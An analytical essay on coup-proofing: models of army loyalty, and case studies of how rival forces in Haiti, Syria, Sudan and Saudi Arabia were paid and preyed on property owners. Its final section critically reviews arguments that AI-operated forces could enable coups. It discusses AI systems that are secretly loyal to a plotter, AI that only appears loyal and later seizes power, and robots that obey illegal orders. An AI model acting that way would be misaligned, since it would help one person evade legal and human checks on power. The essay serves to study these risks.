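### Whether a ruler can keep a good army

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers prefer incompetent officers. In their model, the ruler appoints the most competent general he can find from a group that benefits from his rule and, if necessary, limits the general's resources to keep him loyal.

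The table uses the values from the earlier illustration of the model, with competence at 1, the loyal general's benefit at 0.3 and the cost of a coup at 0.2. The third column gives the most resources the general can have without preferring a coup.

| Outside threat | Ruler's own defences | Most resources a loyal general can have | Chance that he beats the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.64 | 62% |
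| 4 | 1 | 3.11 | 44% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.70 | 36% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.34 | 52% |

If the enemy threat is ten times as large, the ruler can arm his general more than three times as heavily. A strong army is then safer for the ruler to keep, because a usurper would have to face the same enemy. Even so, the army is more likely to lose than it would be against the smaller threat.

In the last row, the ruler has twice the defences, as he might with a larger guard, and the general can have about 40 per cent more resources and still stay loyal. A counterweight can therefore permit a stronger army if the ruler can pay for both. McMahon and Slantchev's model sets no limit on his budget, so it leaves out the main way guards weaken armies. It also assumes that his own defences are no use against the outside enemy, which was not true of Saddam's Republican Guard.

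They tested their claim about competence on Iraq. They take Talmadge's work to imply that Saddam valued able generals only while Iran threatened him. If so, he should have replaced those generals once the war ended in 1988. They looked for the 27 men, apart from Saddam, who had served in the high command in 1987 or 1988. By 1990 or 1991, eleven held the same position, eight had been promoted, two had retired and two had died. They could not trace the other four. Even if Saddam had purged all four, he would have kept 76 per cent of those still alive.

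These figures are evidence against a wholesale return by Saddam to appointing cronies. But Talmadge's account also covers training, command and communication, and a ruler can restrict all three without dismissing anyone. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's army again showed little ability to carry out complex operations. Saddam may have kept his good generals but stopped them from using their skills.

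The earlier condition for a guard, πR ≥ c, can illustrate Paine's worry that a competent army will stand aside because it expects to survive the ruler's fall. Suppose an army's position is worth 50 and fighting for the ruler costs it 10. A weak army raises the ruler's chance of survival by 0.3 and expects his successor to disband it. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 to this army, which exceeds the cost, so it fights. A competent army raises the ruler's chance of survival by 0.6 but has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its position under the successor. Its expected loss if the ruler falls is only 0.2 × 50 = 10, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the cost, and it does not fight.

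The two arguments differ over what happens to soldiers when the ruler loses. In McMahon and Slantchev's, the general gets nothing if the outside enemy wins, so he has a strong reason to fight it. In Paine's, a competent army may keep its position. But if the enemy would destroy the army too, the competent army in the example stands to lose all 50, and fighting is worth 30 to it, so the ruler can rely on it. Whether the ruler can rely on a competent army therefore depends on what the enemy intends to do with the soldiers as well as how strong the enemy is.

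The best evidence would come from comparing equally capable armies facing equally strong enemies, one of which offers to keep the opposing officers while the other threatens to purge them. Paine's reasoning implies that the army whose officers are offered their posts should desert more often. If both armies fight equally hard, McMahon and Slantchev's simpler assumption is good enough. Letters, interviews and captured records could also show what officers expected before they chose whether to fight.

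Existing evidence does not settle the matter. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that coups become less likely during long wars between states. This fits McMahon and Slantchev, but Talmadge and Piplani argue that the reason is that war closes off many of the ways in which elites plot and carry out coups. Counting coups also misses cases in which an army stands aside. Weak armies also fail to fight, as Maliki's did in 2014 and Syria's in 2024, so desertions support Paine only when the deserters could have won. Dworschak's comparison of Tunisia's presidents counts against Paine, since Bourguiba's better-funded army obeyed him while units of Ben Ali's poorer one joined the protesters.

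Strong enemies do not always keep armies loyal either. McMahon and Slantchev cite Syria, which had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970 while its conflict with Israel continued, and Mali, where soldiers overthrew President Touré in March 2012 during a rebellion. They use these cases to show that a threat remains after the government falls, but the officers staged their coups anyway. In Mali, soldiers had complained before the coup that the government gave them too little to fight with. Evidently, an army facing a serious threat can turn against a ruler it blames for losing.

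Meng and Paine expect rulers who came to power through rebellion to share power credibly with their commanders. Such rulers may avoid much of the trade-off, because they have less need of a rival guard and can let their armies train and communicate freely. North Vietnam's army, which fought well under close political control, came out of such a rebellion.

### What owners lose when the army loses

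An owner who is safe from his ruler can still lose everything to an invader, a rebel government or retreating soldiers who loot. Islamic State seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, and Islamists gained nearly half of Mali in 2012. War also destroys property that nobody captures. Iranian strikes wrecked Iraq's oil terminals at Mina al-Bakr and Khor al-Amaya, and its oil revenue fell sharply.

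In the earlier example with four coup attempts every hundred years, counterweights cut the yearly risk of a successful coup by about 1.4 percentage points. In Powell's African data, moving from one force to two was associated with a rise of 0.7 percentage points in the yearly risk of a new civil conflict. If the second force caused both changes, it would leave an owner worse off if he would lose more than twice as much in a civil conflict as in a coup. The figures don't show how many owners are in that position, because they come from different samples and the first uses an invented rate of coup attempts.

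The risk that war poses to property probably depends heavily on where the owner lives. The ruler keeps his best troops near the palace and sends whatever he can spare to the border, so a merchant in the capital is better protected than a border farmer. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that counterbalancing changes how much effectiveness government troops lose as they fight farther from the capital. The ruler may have little reason to correct the imbalance, even though landowners lose their land when a province falls. Sudduth cites research suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes can often survive a military defeat because their officers are in no position to punish them for it.

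## How rival forces were paid in Haiti, Syria, Sudan and Saudi Arabia

Troops that a ruler keeps near the palace may protect a merchant from invaders and still take a share of his business. How much they take depends partly on how the ruler pays them. François Duvalier of Haiti left much of his militia to live off the population, while Saudi kings paid their National Guard from oil revenue. The forces in Syria and Sudan combined official budgets with smuggling, tolls and loot. The source of the money also affected how much the troops stood to lose if the ruler fell.

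### Haiti's militia

Duvalier became president in 1957 and faced a coup attempt in July 1958. He responded by creating a militia, whose members Haitians called Tonton Macoutes after a folktale bogeyman. According to Militias Guidebook's *Tonton Macoutes Semi-official PGM / Volunteers for National Security (Haiti)*, he wanted a black force to offset an army dominated by the mulatto class.

The State Department's *Current Assessment of Haitian Security Forces*, a declassified CIA memorandum from 1969, puts the militia at 5,000 to 7,000 members, about half of them armed, and the army at about 5,100. Duvalier had also weakened the army by closing the military academy and retiring or dismissing more than 75 officers who had trained at American schools. Most of the newer officers reportedly got their commissions after he pardoned them for murder, theft or a similar crime, which left them obligated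 to him.

Later estimates of the militia's size were far higher. The Pro-Government Militias Database, which collects news reports on such groups, includes a 1986 report that put the Macoutes at about 500,000 at their height. That would have been one Haitian in twelve, so the figure probably includes many supporters who never carried a gun. According to another report from the same week, members in the capital received some compensation, but those in the interior lived on what they could extort from peasants.

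The CIA's analysts wrote that many militia commanders treated their posts as a licence to abuse their peasant neighbours and even take their property. Duvalier's favourites did better, because he let several leading Macoutes run illegal businesses and take part in smuggling. But he thought alienating the peasants was a needless risk, and he periodically ordered the militia to behave. In October 1968, after complaints from residents of Cap-Haïtien, he disarmed the units there and appointed new leaders. A peasant's best protection was therefore the chance that Duvalier would hear of his grievance and consider it dangerous.

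Extortion saved Duvalier from having to pay the militia, but it did not give him a force that could fight well. The militia had never defeated an invading group on its own, and the army's units in the capital had the best weapons. The analysts expected the army to play the leading part in any succession. They also thought that some Macoutes, who were widely hated and had made fortunes, might try to seize power or back someone who would let them keep their positions.

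Duvalier died in 1971 and left the presidency to his son Jean-Claude, who fled the country in 1986. A provisional government under General Henri Namphy then officially disbanded the militia, but nobody disarmed its members, and many continued to operate informally for years. They had lost the president's favour, but they could still live by extortion as long as they had guns and their victims had no police to call.

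### Syria's Fourth Division

Hafez al-Asad created the Defence Companies to protect his government from the army and paid their soldiers more than regular troops. After his brother Rifaat used them to challenge him in 1984, Asad turned the core of the force into an ordinary division and cut its pay to the army's level, according to Quinlivan. Rifaat had also begun to lose men during the confrontation. Some of his soldiers were Murshidis, members of a branch of the Alawites, and their sheikhs reportedly ordered them to leave his units.

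The Fourth Division took in former members of the Defence Companies. Before the civil war it had about 15,000 men, most of them Alawites, and guarded the western side of Damascus. Asad's son Maher was its real leader long before he formally took command in 2018. Maher's brother Bashar had become president in 2000. *The Economic Networks of the Fourth Division During the Syrian Conflict* (Aldassouky 2020) draws on more than eighteen interviews with merchants, journalists, defectors and men still working for the division. Many spoke anonymously, and some had reason to dislike the division.

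The division received money from the defence ministry and from a separate palace budget, and its security bureau raised more through illegal business. The bureau traded in antiquities, sometimes disguising its excavations as military camps, and sold protection to other parts of the state. A former military intelligence officer said that in 2010 the bureau asked for 50 million Syrian pounds from his agency's post at al-Bukamal, on the Iraqi border, and 30 million from the post at al-Mayadin, in monthly cash payments. Together these were worth about $1.7 million at the time.

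The civil war that began in 2011 greatly expanded this business. When government forces recaptured Darayya, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2016, groups of looters took household appliances, and then the division's men took the metal. The bureau forced dealers around Damascus to sell scrap only to a company belonging to Muhammad Hamsho, a businessman close to Maher. The dealers received about 1,500 pounds for a kilo of copper worth about 5,000. The division also helped Hamsho and other steel producers exclude competitors, and around 30 iron-melting factories in Aleppo closed.

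An activist estimated Hamsho's profits from scrap at about $10 million a month in early 2019. That may be too high, because Syria's copper exports in all of 2017 were worth only about $14 million, although he also dealt in iron and sold copper within Syria. Displaced owners lost pipes and wiring, and local activists cited in Chatham House's *The role of the Syrian Army's Fourth Division* said the division's networks also bought up homes from people who had fled Darayya, passed the homes to protégés of Iran and collected kickbacks.

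### Selling the right to collect tolls

The division also made money from trade between parts of Syria held by different sides. It charged merchants for armed escorts and sold businessmen the right to collect fees at internal crossings. Aldassouky gives the example of Khaled Hboubati, who in 2017 obtained the contract for a crossing in Daraa, in the south, for 700 million pounds a month, or roughly $1.4 million. The contract let him charge everyone who used the crossing, both as a reward for supporting the government and as compensation for losses since 2011, when he had to close a casino project and lost his trade in dried apricots.

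Other contracts lasted a month. A man displaced from the countryside north of Homs described monthly auctions in a tent, where a smuggler known as Ghawar sold the right to bring in a certain quantity of goods. Short contracts encourage high charges. Suppose merchants bring 40 loads a month and would pay up to 100 a load this month, but will use another route in future if the charge is above 50. A contractor who holds the crossing for a month earns 4,000 by charging 100 and only 2,000 by charging 50. One who holds it for a year would charge 50, because he would earn 24,000 instead of 4,000. Ghawar could expect lower bids once merchants left, but he was paid in advance and could replace a contractor he no longer trusted.

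The evidence for individual tolls is much weaker than for contracts. DeirEzzor24's *The Fourth Division increases the fees for the crossing of hay trucks* (2022), a report by a local news site, gives tolls of 400,000 Syrian pounds for a large truck and 200,000 for a small one at a checkpoint in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The larger toll was worth about $100 on the black market. A driver told the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, that he paid nearly ten million pounds in levies on a trip from Damascus to al-Bukamal, with the largest share going to the Fourth Division. None of these figures is an average, and sums from different years cannot be compared directly because the pound lost so much value during the war.

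Some merchants responded to the charges by moving away or closing their shops. A sheep trader told Al-Monitor (2020) that he had to pay each armed group in the areas of Deir ez-Zor where he worked. He eventually moved to Hasakah, which the rival Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces controlled. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights reported that nearly all the shops in al-Mayadin closed in protest against levies that had raised prices and driven away customers. The Fourth Division and pro-Iranian militias both operated in al-Mayadin and in the areas the sheep trader left, so traders there faced something close to the roadblocks in the earlier toll example.

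By 2018 the Fourth Division had pushed out its main competitors in the escort business, but the security agencies and other army units still collected tolls at their own checkpoints. The division also did not fully control its own soldiers' incomes. According to the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, soldiers bribed their superiors for postings to busy roads and the Lebanese border. They then had to recover the money from the people who passed through.

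### Why the division did not save the president

The president could still overrule the division. In August 2019 someone close to the division tried to become general manager of the port of Latakia, where it had offices and inspected cargo, but Bashar al-Asad supported the existing manager. The division's leaders and business partners therefore had privileges that a new ruler would almost certainly take away. If privileges bind guards more closely than salaries do, as argued earlier, they should have been willing to fight for al-Asad.

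Rebels overthrew Asad in December 2024, as The Century Foundation's *Road Warriors* recounts. They began their offensive on 27 November and captured Aleppo within days. On 4 December Asad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but by 8 December he had fled and the rebels were in Damascus. The Fourth Division did not defend the capital effectively.

The condition πR ≥ c suggests two possible reasons. After Aleppo and Hama fell so quickly, the division's soldiers may have thought that their resistance would make little difference, in which case π was close to zero and even very large privileges would not have made it worth risking their lives. The privileges may also have been small for most soldiers. Hamsho and the senior officers made fortunes, but a conscript at an unprofitable checkpoint had little to lose, and one who had bribed his way to a better post had already spent part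 of its value on the bribe. Interviews with former soldiers could show which reason mattered more. Syria's main foreign allies, Russia and Iran, were also less able to help than earlier in the war.

The change of government removed the division's checkpoints, but the Century Foundation describes a later strike by small truck owners and drivers, who complained that the new government's partial deregulation of freight was putting them out of work. Truckers who suffered under the old controls may also have depended on some of the rules.

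### The Rapid Support Forces and Bashir

Omar al-Bashir seized power in Sudan in 1989 and set several security services against one another to protect himself from a coup. Each service had its own economic empire, according to Noria Research. He later added the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, a camel trader and militia leader from Darfur.

The RSF grew out of the Janjaweed, Arab militias that the government had used since 2003 against rebels in Darfur. Instead of paying such militias, Sudanese governments had long encouraged them to pillage their opponents' villages (Craze and Makawi, *The Republic of Kadamol*, 2025). Looting was therefore a form of pay before these men had any part in protecting Bashir from the army. By 2013 he doubted that he could control the militias and feared a coup by his own high command. He put former Janjaweed into the RSF,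 a new force outside the army, under the intelligence service, and in 2017 placed it directly under the presidency.

Sudan's government paid the wages of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) and provided instructors. Foreign contracts then made the RSF much more attractive to recruits. From 2015 Bashir sent soldiers to fight in Yemen for a Saudi-led coalition. An RSF soldier earned about $22,000 for a six-month deployment, plus a lump sum of about $10,000 when he came home, far more than an army soldier earned in Sudan. The RSF had about 6,000 men in 2013. Estimates for early 2023 range from 70,000 to 300,000, the RSF's own figure.

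Gold gave Hemedti another source of income. Sudan lost most of its oil exports when South Sudan became independent in 2011, and gold became its main source of hard currency. Hemedti defeated a rival, Musa Hilal, and took over the mines at Jebel Amer in North Darfur. African Business' *Sudan's gold* (2019) cites a report for the UN Security Council which found that Hilal's militia had been making up to $54 million a year there.

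Researchers disagree about how important the gold money was. Soliman and Baldo (2025), in *Gold and the war in Sudan*, consider gold an important factor in both the coup of October 2021 and the present war. Craze and Makawi think its role in the RSF's rise has been much overstated. Hemedti earned more from levies on prospectors and mining businesses than from digging. The profits went to his family's company, while the state and foreign contracts paid most of the RSF's costs. At the $32,000 a man paid for Yemen, the $54 million from gold would have covered only about 1,700 deployments.

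Gold could still have mattered politically even if it did not pay most of the soldiers. It made Bashir rely on the RSF to hold mining areas and strengthened Hemedti's relationship with the United Arab Emirates, which imports much of Africa's gold. Other Sudanese bore some of the cost. To discourage smuggling, the central bank bought gold at inflated prices, partly from Hemedti's family company, and lost money.

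In April 2019, after months of protests, Hemedti joined the army in removing Bashir. The RSF's sources of income made this less risky for him than for a favourite who depended on the president. The Sudanese state, which would outlast Bashir, paid the RSF's wages, and the force also had foreign patrons and its own businesses. In the terms used earlier, R was low because Hemedti could expect to keep most of what he had. This expectation proved right, at least at first. The Rift Valley Institute's *Security elites and gold mining in Sudan's economic transition* (2019) reports that the off-the-books operations of the RSF, the army and the intelligence service continued unabated.

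### The war in Sudan

Hemedti and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, shared power after Bashir's fall and together overthrew the transitional government in October 2021. During later talks on a return to civilian rule, they disagreed over the army's demand that the RSF quickly merge into it. Hemedti would have lost his separate command, and with it the means of defending his wealth. War broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, though who started it is disputed.

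Looting soon became part of how the RSF paid its fighters. Senior commanders organised raids on Khartoum's banks, and Craze and Makawi report that some of the cash went on wages. Newer recruits received a small lump sum and the promise of loot. Fighters who had at first asked residents for food and water began evicting them and using their homes as command posts. Later the RSF let new recruits empty whole neighbourhoods in return for a share of the loot. People could buy stolen furniture, medicine, cars and jewellery in what became known as Dagalo markets.

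Merchants in those markets paid 500 to 1,000 Sudanese pounds a day (about $0.83 to $1.65) for protection. Sometimes several RSF men collected it from the same merchant on the same day. On the roads, fighters charged according to the value of the cargo and kept the money in place of wages. As in Aceh, tolls multiplied without rivalry between commanders, here because the leader let his men collect their own pay.

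The RSF behaved differently in Sharq al-Nil, a district in the north-east of the capital where many of its supporters had owned property before the war. It ran police stations and courts there, which dealt with theft by its own recruits. It gave traders free permits at checkpoints and charged no income tax. In some border areas, where it competed with the army for local support, it also charged lower taxes. These exceptions fit the view that armed men protect the property of people they depend on. But the RSF did not extend this protection to residents of richer districts across the river, who had no such connection to it.

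Payment in loot also interrupted the RSF's advance, because after capturing a town its fighters stripped it and took the goods home or to market. Craze and Makawi argue that the RSF's coalition always needed new territory, because its members would drift away without it. RSF fighters behaved much like Olson's roving bandits. When they took Wad Medani in December 2023, they looted vehicles, factories, homes and warehouses, including a World Food Programme store with enough food to feed 1.5 million people for a month.

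The army recaptured Khartoum in the spring of 2025, and the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, that October. A year later the army held the capital and most of the north and centre, while the RSF held Darfur and parts of the south, according to DW's *Sudan* (2026). Estimates of deaths range from 40,000 to 250,000, and the war has displaced more than 12 million people. RSF men still profit from gold. The Sudan Tribune (2026) reported in August that most of Darfur's mining concessions had become closed camps under RSF control.

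The RSF was losing ground in Kordofan, in central Sudan, by November 2026. The army had captured Al Khuway and advanced to within about 60 kilometres of Al Nuhud, an important commercial city, according to The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026). An analyst at the conflict monitor Acled said that defeats and a wave of defections by RSF commanders were weakening the force. Craze and Makawi's argument implies that such defections would follow once there was less to loot, but the defectors may simply have thought that the army was winning.

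*Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) describes small RSF gains in the south-east and slow army advances in the west. On 30 November both sides claimed successes in Blue Nile state, but Radio Dabanga could not verify the claims (*Fighting Intensifies as Sudan’s Warring Parties Both Claim Control of Blue Nile*, 2026). There was no truce. The RSF had publicly accepted a proposal in November 2025, but the army had not signed it, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026).

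### Saudi Arabia's National Guard

Saudi kings could pay a rival force without taking money from private owners. Quinlivan writes that Ibn Saud rewarded loyal tribes with gold and rifles long before anyone found oil in his kingdom. His successors passed oil money to the tribes largely through the National Guard, where many men served under their own tribal leaders, which allowed their families to stay in their traditional areas. Some Guard troops were stationed at Hufuf to protect the oil installations that funded their pay.

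Different branches of the royal family controlled Saudi Arabia's armed forces for decades. Prince Abdullah, who later became king, commanded the National Guard from the early 1960s, while two of his half-brothers ran the defence and interior ministries. Abdullah's son Mutaib took over the Guard in 2010. Abdullah died in January 2015, and the new king, Salman, made his son Mohammed defence minister. In June 2017 Salman made his son crown prince in place of Mohammed bin Nayef, who also lost the interior ministry. In July a new agency that answered to the king took over that ministry's main security forces, which left Mutaib's Guard as the last large force under a rival branch.

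On 4 November 2017 Salman dismissed Mutaib and set up an anti-corruption committee under the crown prince, with power to arrest suspects and seize assets. The authorities detained Mutaib and dozens of other princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Most of those who agreed to hand over assets went free. The authorities released Mutaib later that month, and a Saudi official told reporters that the prince had agreed to pay more than $1 billion.

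The decrees and detentions are well documented, but the amounts recovered are uncertain. The attorney general said in January 2018 that the authorities had summoned 381 people, many of them as witnesses, and had reached settlements worth more than 400 billion riyals (about $106 billion) in property, companies, securities and cash. The government did not publish most of the evidence or the terms, so outsiders cannot check the total or tell how much of the wealth was corruptly acquired. The finance minister later reported receipts of about 50 billion riyals for 2018. Non-cash assets and later payments could explain some of the difference. Journalists reported that guards had physically abused some detainees, which the government denied.

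The timing gives some support to the view that rival commanders had protected elite property. The king did not seize assets on this scale while three branches of the family each controlled a force, and he began doing so on the night he took over the last of the three forces. By then, the chance that a seizure would lead to his overthrow (d in the earlier condition for a credible promise) had fallen, so he had less reason to leave rich families alone.

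Other explanations fit the same dates. The price of oil had fallen by about half since 2014 and the government was running large deficits, so it had more to gain from seizing assets. Mutaib was also a possible rival for the throne, and the crown prince might have removed him even if there had been no business wealth to seize. The dismissal and the detentions came on the same night, which left no interval to observe whether other owners kept their property after the Guard changed commanders.

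The Guard's behaviour counts against the strongest version of the argument. Its soldiers accepted a new commander without any known resistance, so by the test suggested earlier the force belonged to the king, not Mutaib. They had little reason to risk their lives for Mutaib, since oil revenue would keep paying their salaries under his successor. Mutaib's command may still have given other families some protection before 2017, if the king could not be sure that the Guard would stay loyal in a crisis. But that uncertainty ended when the king dismissed Mutaib and nobody fought back.

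### What the four cases have in common

| Force | Reason for creating it | How its members were paid | Effect on property | When the ruler or balance fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonton Macoutes | Check the army after a coup attempt | Extortion, some pay, smuggling | Peasants lost property; favourites gained | Officially disbanded in 1986 but kept their weapons |
| Defence Companies and Fourth Division | Protect the Asads from army coups | State budgets, tolls, scrap, smuggling | Traders and displaced owners lost; allied businessmen gained | Did not save Bashar al-Asad in 2024 |
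| Rapid Support Forces | Fight rebels and check the army | State wages, foreign contracts, gold, later loot | Mass looting; lighter treatment of supporters | Helped remove Bashir in 2019, then fought the army |
| Saudi National Guard | Check the army and bind tribes to the royal family | Oil-funded salaries and subsidies | Little direct taking; possible protection for elites until 2017 | Accepted a new commander |

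The three forces that relied partly on extortion, tolls or loot took a great deal from ordinary owners, while the one with regular salaries from oil took little. This fits the argument that other people bear the cost of a ruler's safety when he cannot pay for it from the treasury. But the Saudi Guard also operated in a rich country without a civil war. Syria's Fourth Division was already a counterweight before 2011, but its illegal business in those years seems to have consisted mainly of antiquities and payments from border posts. It greatly expanded its tolls and looting only after the war started. War may therefore explain more of the damage than the division of the armed forces does, although in Sudan that division was a cause of the war.

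Weak government may also explain the extortion. *Pro-Government Militias and the Repertoires of Illicit State Violence* (Ahram, 2015) finds in data from many countries that militias are most common where the state has little capacity, and that they tend to persist once they exist. A government that cannot collect taxes or supervise its police may tolerate extortion whether or not it is trying to balance its army. The Janjaweed were looting villages before Bashir turned any of them into a guard. Sudan's regular army also has large interests in land, property, banking and manufacturing, so owners might not be safe even if the army had no rival.

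These countries are also included because their forces became notorious or their rulers fell. We cannot tell from them how often counterweights harm property, since governments that simply paid their guards salaries attract less research. The evidence is also uneven, because defectors and opponents supplied much of the information about Syria, and the Saudi government is the main source for the value of its own settlements. No source for any of the four countries measures owners' losses both before and after a ruler created the force.

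A better test would compare similar districts within one country when a second force moves into some of them but not others. Researchers can collect some of the necessary data, as Olken and Barron's surveyors did by recording truckers' payments in Aceh as troops left and checkpoints closed. Researchers would need records of tolls, seizures and business closures from before the move, and would need to know that the ruler had not chosen the districts because they were already rich or dangerous.

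## The case that loyal AI-operated forces would end the need for rival guards

Rulers in Haiti, Syria, Sudan and Saudi Arabia paid their guards in different ways, but all relied on people who could refuse to fight. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence. If they are right, a ruler with an AI-operated force might not need rival guards, and other people would no longer have to pay for the guards' loyalty.

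### Power without people who can refuse

Davidson and his co-authors observe that even dictators rely on others. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out decisions and workers produce what the government taxes, so each group holds some power. AI systems that did this work could have what the three call singular loyalty, openly obeying one person or a small group. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about armies, because someone who commanded robots and drones instead of soldiers could stage a coup without persuading anyone to join it. Strikes might then fail, since AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him.

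Davidson told Filan in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. A president who wanted to overturn the law would therefore get little help from them. But it might be legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief. He also mentioned officers in Ghana who took power and later gave it up because they needed the cooperation of a society deeply dissatisfied with them. Sufficiently capable AI might let such officers do without that cooperation.

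Heather Roff made an early version of the argument in 2016, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She expected authoritarian rulers to want autonomous weapons mainly for use at home. Rulers would not have to pay rents to such weapons, and could intimidate members of their own coalition instead of rewarding them. Roff accepted that governments also need officials, and that people might eventually rise up. But she thought history was a poor guide to repression that did not depend on people, because every system so far had depended on them, and she called people corruptible, jealous and fickle.

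*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which security forces restrain governments today. They can overthrow a government that antagonises them, or let someone else do so. They can also refuse particular orders, as an organisation or individually. Automation would weaken both restraints. AI systems under firm control would also build no power bases of their own, take no bribes and raise no objections of conscience. Rifaat al-Asad's brigades and Aceh's checkpoints show why a ruler might find this attractive.

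An AI-operated force with a fixed loyalty would also change how a coup unfolds. Unlike the officers in Singh's account, it would not switch to the likely winner, so a plotter would gain much less by seizing the broadcasting station.

This loyalty might also outlast the ruler's human supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the texts unchanged. They recommend *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, for a longer treatment of how regimes could make themselves last.

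### What would have to be true

A ruler could safely dismiss his rival guards only if machines replaced soldiers entirely, remained reliably loyal to him, and could not be redirected by anyone else. He would also have to build the force before his officers could stop him.

Davidson and his co-authors mostly assume that machines will be able to replace soldiers. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy and can also control robots. They say that this is far beyond the systems of 2025, though many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1. Running one around the clock for six months would cost about $79,000 at $18 an hour and under $4,400 at less than $1. An RSF soldier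 received about $32,000 for six months in Yemen. But robots can't replace soldiers until they can do the same job, and Forethought acknowledges that this would take significant technological progress.

A coup would not require complete automation. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson thinks that a tenth of an automated force could carry out a coup if it was secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing. A ruler who wants to dismiss his guards needs much more, because if nine-tenths of his army is human, he still has to worry about what those soldiers will do.

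The case for loyal machines depends mainly on whether leaders would want them and whether others would allow them. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI systems to put a leader's orders above the law by default, and they think designers will face pressure to prevent this. But a head of state can demand obedience as commander of the armed forces, and a war may rush the decision. Rules for when a machine should refuse an order are also hard to write. In one of their scenarios, the military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

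These are good reasons to expect leaders to seek obedient machines, but they do not show that engineers can make them reliably obedient. Forethought's warning about coups holds even if they can't, because a leader might seize power with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and rule until the systems took power for themselves. But a ruler who dismissed his human guards would need the machines to be reliable, because nobody would be left to protect him from them.

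MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea of saving a copy of a loyal model is the best reason to think that loyalty could last. But the copy would not improve while foreign armies did, so a ruler with strong enemies would need newer models and would have to establish the loyalty of each one.

Forethought offers no support for the premise that nobody else could redirect the force, and devotes much of its analysis to hidden loyalties and hacking. The argument that loyal machines would end the need for rival guards therefore goes further than the argument that they would make coups easier.

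Davidson and his co-authors give reasons to think a leader could build such a force in time. Military competition would encourage automation, and officials might dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative. A head of state could also abuse the procurement system to build a personal guard. However, armies already seem to retaliate against some new counterweights, and they would have even more reason to act against a force that would replace them altogether. A ruler might avoid this only by keeping the project secret or finishing it very quickly.

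### How far armed forces have replaced soldiers

Armed forces were still far from replacing their soldiers in March 2026. Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official who oversaw the office responsible for the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used such weapons since the early 1980s. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, can select and shoot down incoming missiles once an operator switches on its algorithm. Some missiles find an enemy radar without human control after launch.

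Newer weapons can search an area for a particular type of tank and attack when an image classifier recognises one. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, some drones can fly the last kilometre on their own. But a person still launches them. The AI company Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, partly over Anthropic's view that large language models were not ready to power autonomous weapons. Horowitz agreed that the models were not ready, and said that as far as he knew the Pentagon had not been trying to use them this way.

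These weapons take over the last stage of an attack but leave the decision to begin it with an officer. The operator of a Phalanx gun, for example, can still refuse to switch it on. A ruler who automates his gunners therefore still depends on his colonels. Horowitz (2026) notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have also said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. The military analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades before war begins to move faster than humans can manage.

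Partial automation could help a ruler long before that. A reader of Duck of Minerva pointed out in a comment on Roff's post that robots for riot control might need human operators, but fewer of them than the police they replaced. The operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them and digital records would show what each operator had done.

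This would relax the limit that Quinlivan found on trusted communities. Schneider imagines one person eventually controlling fifty drones. At that rate, 200 operators could run 10,000 machines, one for each lower-ranking soldier in a division. If every man aged 20 to 39 served, a community of about 1,400 could supply the operators, while supplying 10,000 soldiers would take a community of more than 70,000. A ruler could find 200 operators among his relatives and neighbours and afford to pay them very well. But each operator who changed sides could take fifty machines with him.

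### What the ruler would save

If all four premises held, the ruler would no longer have to buy loyalty. In the earlier example, an army and one guard cost him 44 when the prize of a coup was worth 200. An AI-operated force with singular loyalty would cost only what he spent to build and run it.

The 20 spent on the guard's privileges matters most to other owners. The ruler would no longer need to weaken the courts or shut merchants out of a market to keep his commanders loyal. He could let anyone import the goods, though he could also keep the monopoly and collect the profit himself.

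The army would be stronger too. In the earlier budget example, a ruler with a single force that he did not need to guard against could send 90 to the front instead of 45, which would raise his chance of beating an enemy with 90 from one in three to one in two. McMahon and Slantchev's limit on what a ruler can safely give a general would also disappear. Under that limit, a general facing a threat of 1 had at most a 62 per cent chance of winning. A ruler who could give his machines resources of 9 would win nine times in ten against the same threat. Farmers near the border would be among those who benefit most.

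The ruler might still make serious mistakes in war. Horowitz told Schneider that he worried less about rogue drones than about senior leaders who trust AI tools too much, because the training and procedures that restrain soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to their leaders. A ruler who stops relying on reports from frightened generals may come to rely on those from an AI system whose errors he cannot recognise.

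### Lower tolls and closer surveillance

Traders would gain from dealing with one force that did not collect tolls for itself. In the earlier toll example, the truckers' combined gain, meaning the value of their trips minus the tolls they pay, is more than twice as large when one force collects as when two do.

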